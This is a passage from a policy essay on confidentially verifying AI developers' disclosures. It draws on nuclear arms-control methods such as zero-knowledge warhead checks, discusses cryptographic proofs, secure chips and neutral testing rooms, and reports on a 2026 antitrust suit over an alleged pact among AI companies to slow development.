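Emery-Xu and colleagues reason that a lead is likely to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. Amodei also estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Publishing exact capabilities could therefore speed up their race, though companies probably mind each other's success less than hostile states do.

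That is an argument for giving capability figures to an auditor or a regulator rather than to rivals, but a weaker argument against disclosing safety work. In both models, a team can't make its own caution conditional on proof that its rival is being cautious, which is largely what a disclosure agreement is meant to allow. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

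### How to verify a warhead without seeing it

Some methods let a party prove a claim without giving up secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements, and in 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. It is meant to let an inspector confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without seeing any image of the inside, which would reveal its design.

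The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile on active duty, where the owner is unlikely to have put a fake. The owner then secretly loads a starting count into every detector that will sit behind the reference and the object being inspected. Finally, the inspector sends a beam of neutrons through both.

Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach each detector with nothing in the way. If a real warhead would let only 300 through to one detector, the owner starts that detector's count at 700. If it would let 850 through to another, the owner starts that count at 150. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, the same as if nothing were in the beam. The owner also randomizes the starting counts so that the usual statistical variation reveals nothing.

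If a fake let 500 neutrons through at the first spot, the total would be 1,200. Random scatter is only about 32, so the inspector would notice. The owner might try to hide the fake by loading 500 instead of 700, so the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference and which behind the object. An owner who had prepared one set for a real warhead and another for a fake would be caught half the time. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the owner's chance of avoiding detection would be 1 in 1,024.

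Researchers tried the method in 2016 on metal cubes, which are much simpler than a warhead. Another limit, which matters for AI, is that the method proves only that two objects match, so the proof is worthless if the reference is a fake.

### What works for large AI models

An inspector could apply the idea of a reference from active service to AI models. A developer would commit cryptographically to the weights it submits for testing, then prove that the same weights produced randomly chosen answers to paying customers. The developer would be reluctant to submit a weak model for the test if it also had to serve that model to its customers.

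Proofs of this kind exist, but Ammann and Dalrymple call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype needs 72 to 94 times the normal compute per chip. Proving one answer in 1,000 would therefore add 7 to 9 percent to the compute needed to run the model, and proving one in 100 would add 72 to 94 percent. At the same ratio, proving a whole 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least 2.3 million H100s instead of 32,000. The ratio comes from answering questions and could be higher for training.

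Secure hardware should be cheaper to run. Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a small processor to each AI chip to certify facts such as how much compute a training run used or whether a model passed a test. A tamper-proof enclosure would erase the secrets inside and disable the chip if anyone interfered. They estimate that a mature prototype would take three years and about $30 million, less than 4 percent of the cost of the chips for one 10²⁶ FLOP training run. They advocate the technology, so their estimate may be optimistic, and it doesn't cover putting the hardware into production. The processor's software would also need updates, and a government might fear that the supplier could use them to spy on it.

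Neutral facilities need no new chips. A developer could bring a copy of its model to a secure room with no outside connection, and the tester could bring secret questions. Only the agreed result would leave the room, and both sides would watch the storage being destroyed afterward. This is practical in 2026 for testing a finished model, which runs on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, but not for watching a full training run. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt a neutral monitor's impartiality or fear that its rival will infiltrate the monitor, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

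The parties can also agree in advance on yes-or-no questions. In the first round of talks on the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round, it devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The treaty still left some chance of undetected violations.

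The AI equivalent is to ask whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP rather than how large it was. But repeated questions can still reveal the figure. If an inspector knows that a company has at most 1,024,000 chips and may choose a new threshold after each answer, ten questions can narrow the total to within 1,000. An agreement should therefore fix the thresholds and limit how often anyone can ask.

### The antitrust suit over pacing

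Rival companies face a legal risk as well. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. The subscribers say the companies breached the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that they get less for their money as a result. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the subscribers want triple damages. They describe the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their evidence consists entirely of public statements and press reports.

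The plaintiffs say the proposal was Amodei's September essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Stan adds that Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

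Altman's statement is weaker evidence than this suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he welcomed consistent federal safety requirements, then said there was no need to wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Building confidence in safety needn't involve an agreement to slow down. Lehane's confirmation seems more useful to the plaintiffs, though that depends on what the companies discussed. If they agreed on a pace, good intentions might not help them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' society that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

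*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's efforts to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. By 16 November the judge had denied its bid to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling concerns who stays in the case and does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

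The plaintiffs want an injunction against joint limits on the pace of development, on computing and training capacity, and on release dates, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). Each company could still slow down by itself, but the injunction would rule out a private agreement on a research compute cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose. It wouldn't obviously stop a company from publishing its own figures.

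American courts judge exchanges of information between rivals by their effect on competition, rather than treating them all as illegal. They are most suspicious of current figures for individual companies in an industry with few firms. An auditor can reduce the legal risk by collecting the figures separately and publishing only old or combined ones. With four companies, though, even an average reveals a lot. If the average research share is 60 percent and a company's own is 50, it knows that the other three average about 63 percent. If the companies have agreed to slow down together, having an auditor check the agreement doesn't make it legal.

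Reporting to a government would help more, particularly if the law required it. A company that obeys a reporting law isn't making a deal with its competitors, and officials can keep its figures from those competitors, as the European AI Office does. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies going ahead without an agency's order or an exemption from Congress, but not to their asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

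### Are secrecy claims an excuse?

Antitrust law and trade secrets give companies legitimate reasons to refuse disclosure. Companies say that outside evaluators could leak their secrets, which is a reasonable worry, but a company with something to hide can cite the same reasons.

Security objections to disclosure have sometimes been genuine and sometimes been excuses. Soviet generals resisted inspections for years on security grounds, but in the mid-1980s the political leadership concluded that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and dropped its opposition. Saddam's fear of inspectors was genuine, though American officials took it for an excuse. In Britain's case, secrecy protected the country and also spared its leaders embarrassment, so calling it an excuse would have been partly right.

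Offering a company a way to answer without revealing its secret is a better test of its objection than guessing at its motives. If the company won't let an auditor take its weights away but agrees to a test in a neutral facility, its objection was probably sincere. If it refuses that too, fear of the weights being stolen no longer explains the refusal. The test works less well for training logs, because nobody has yet shown that a method for checking them confidentially works in a full-size data center. A neutral reviewer could at least read the passages a company wants to withhold and report whether they contain a real trade secret.
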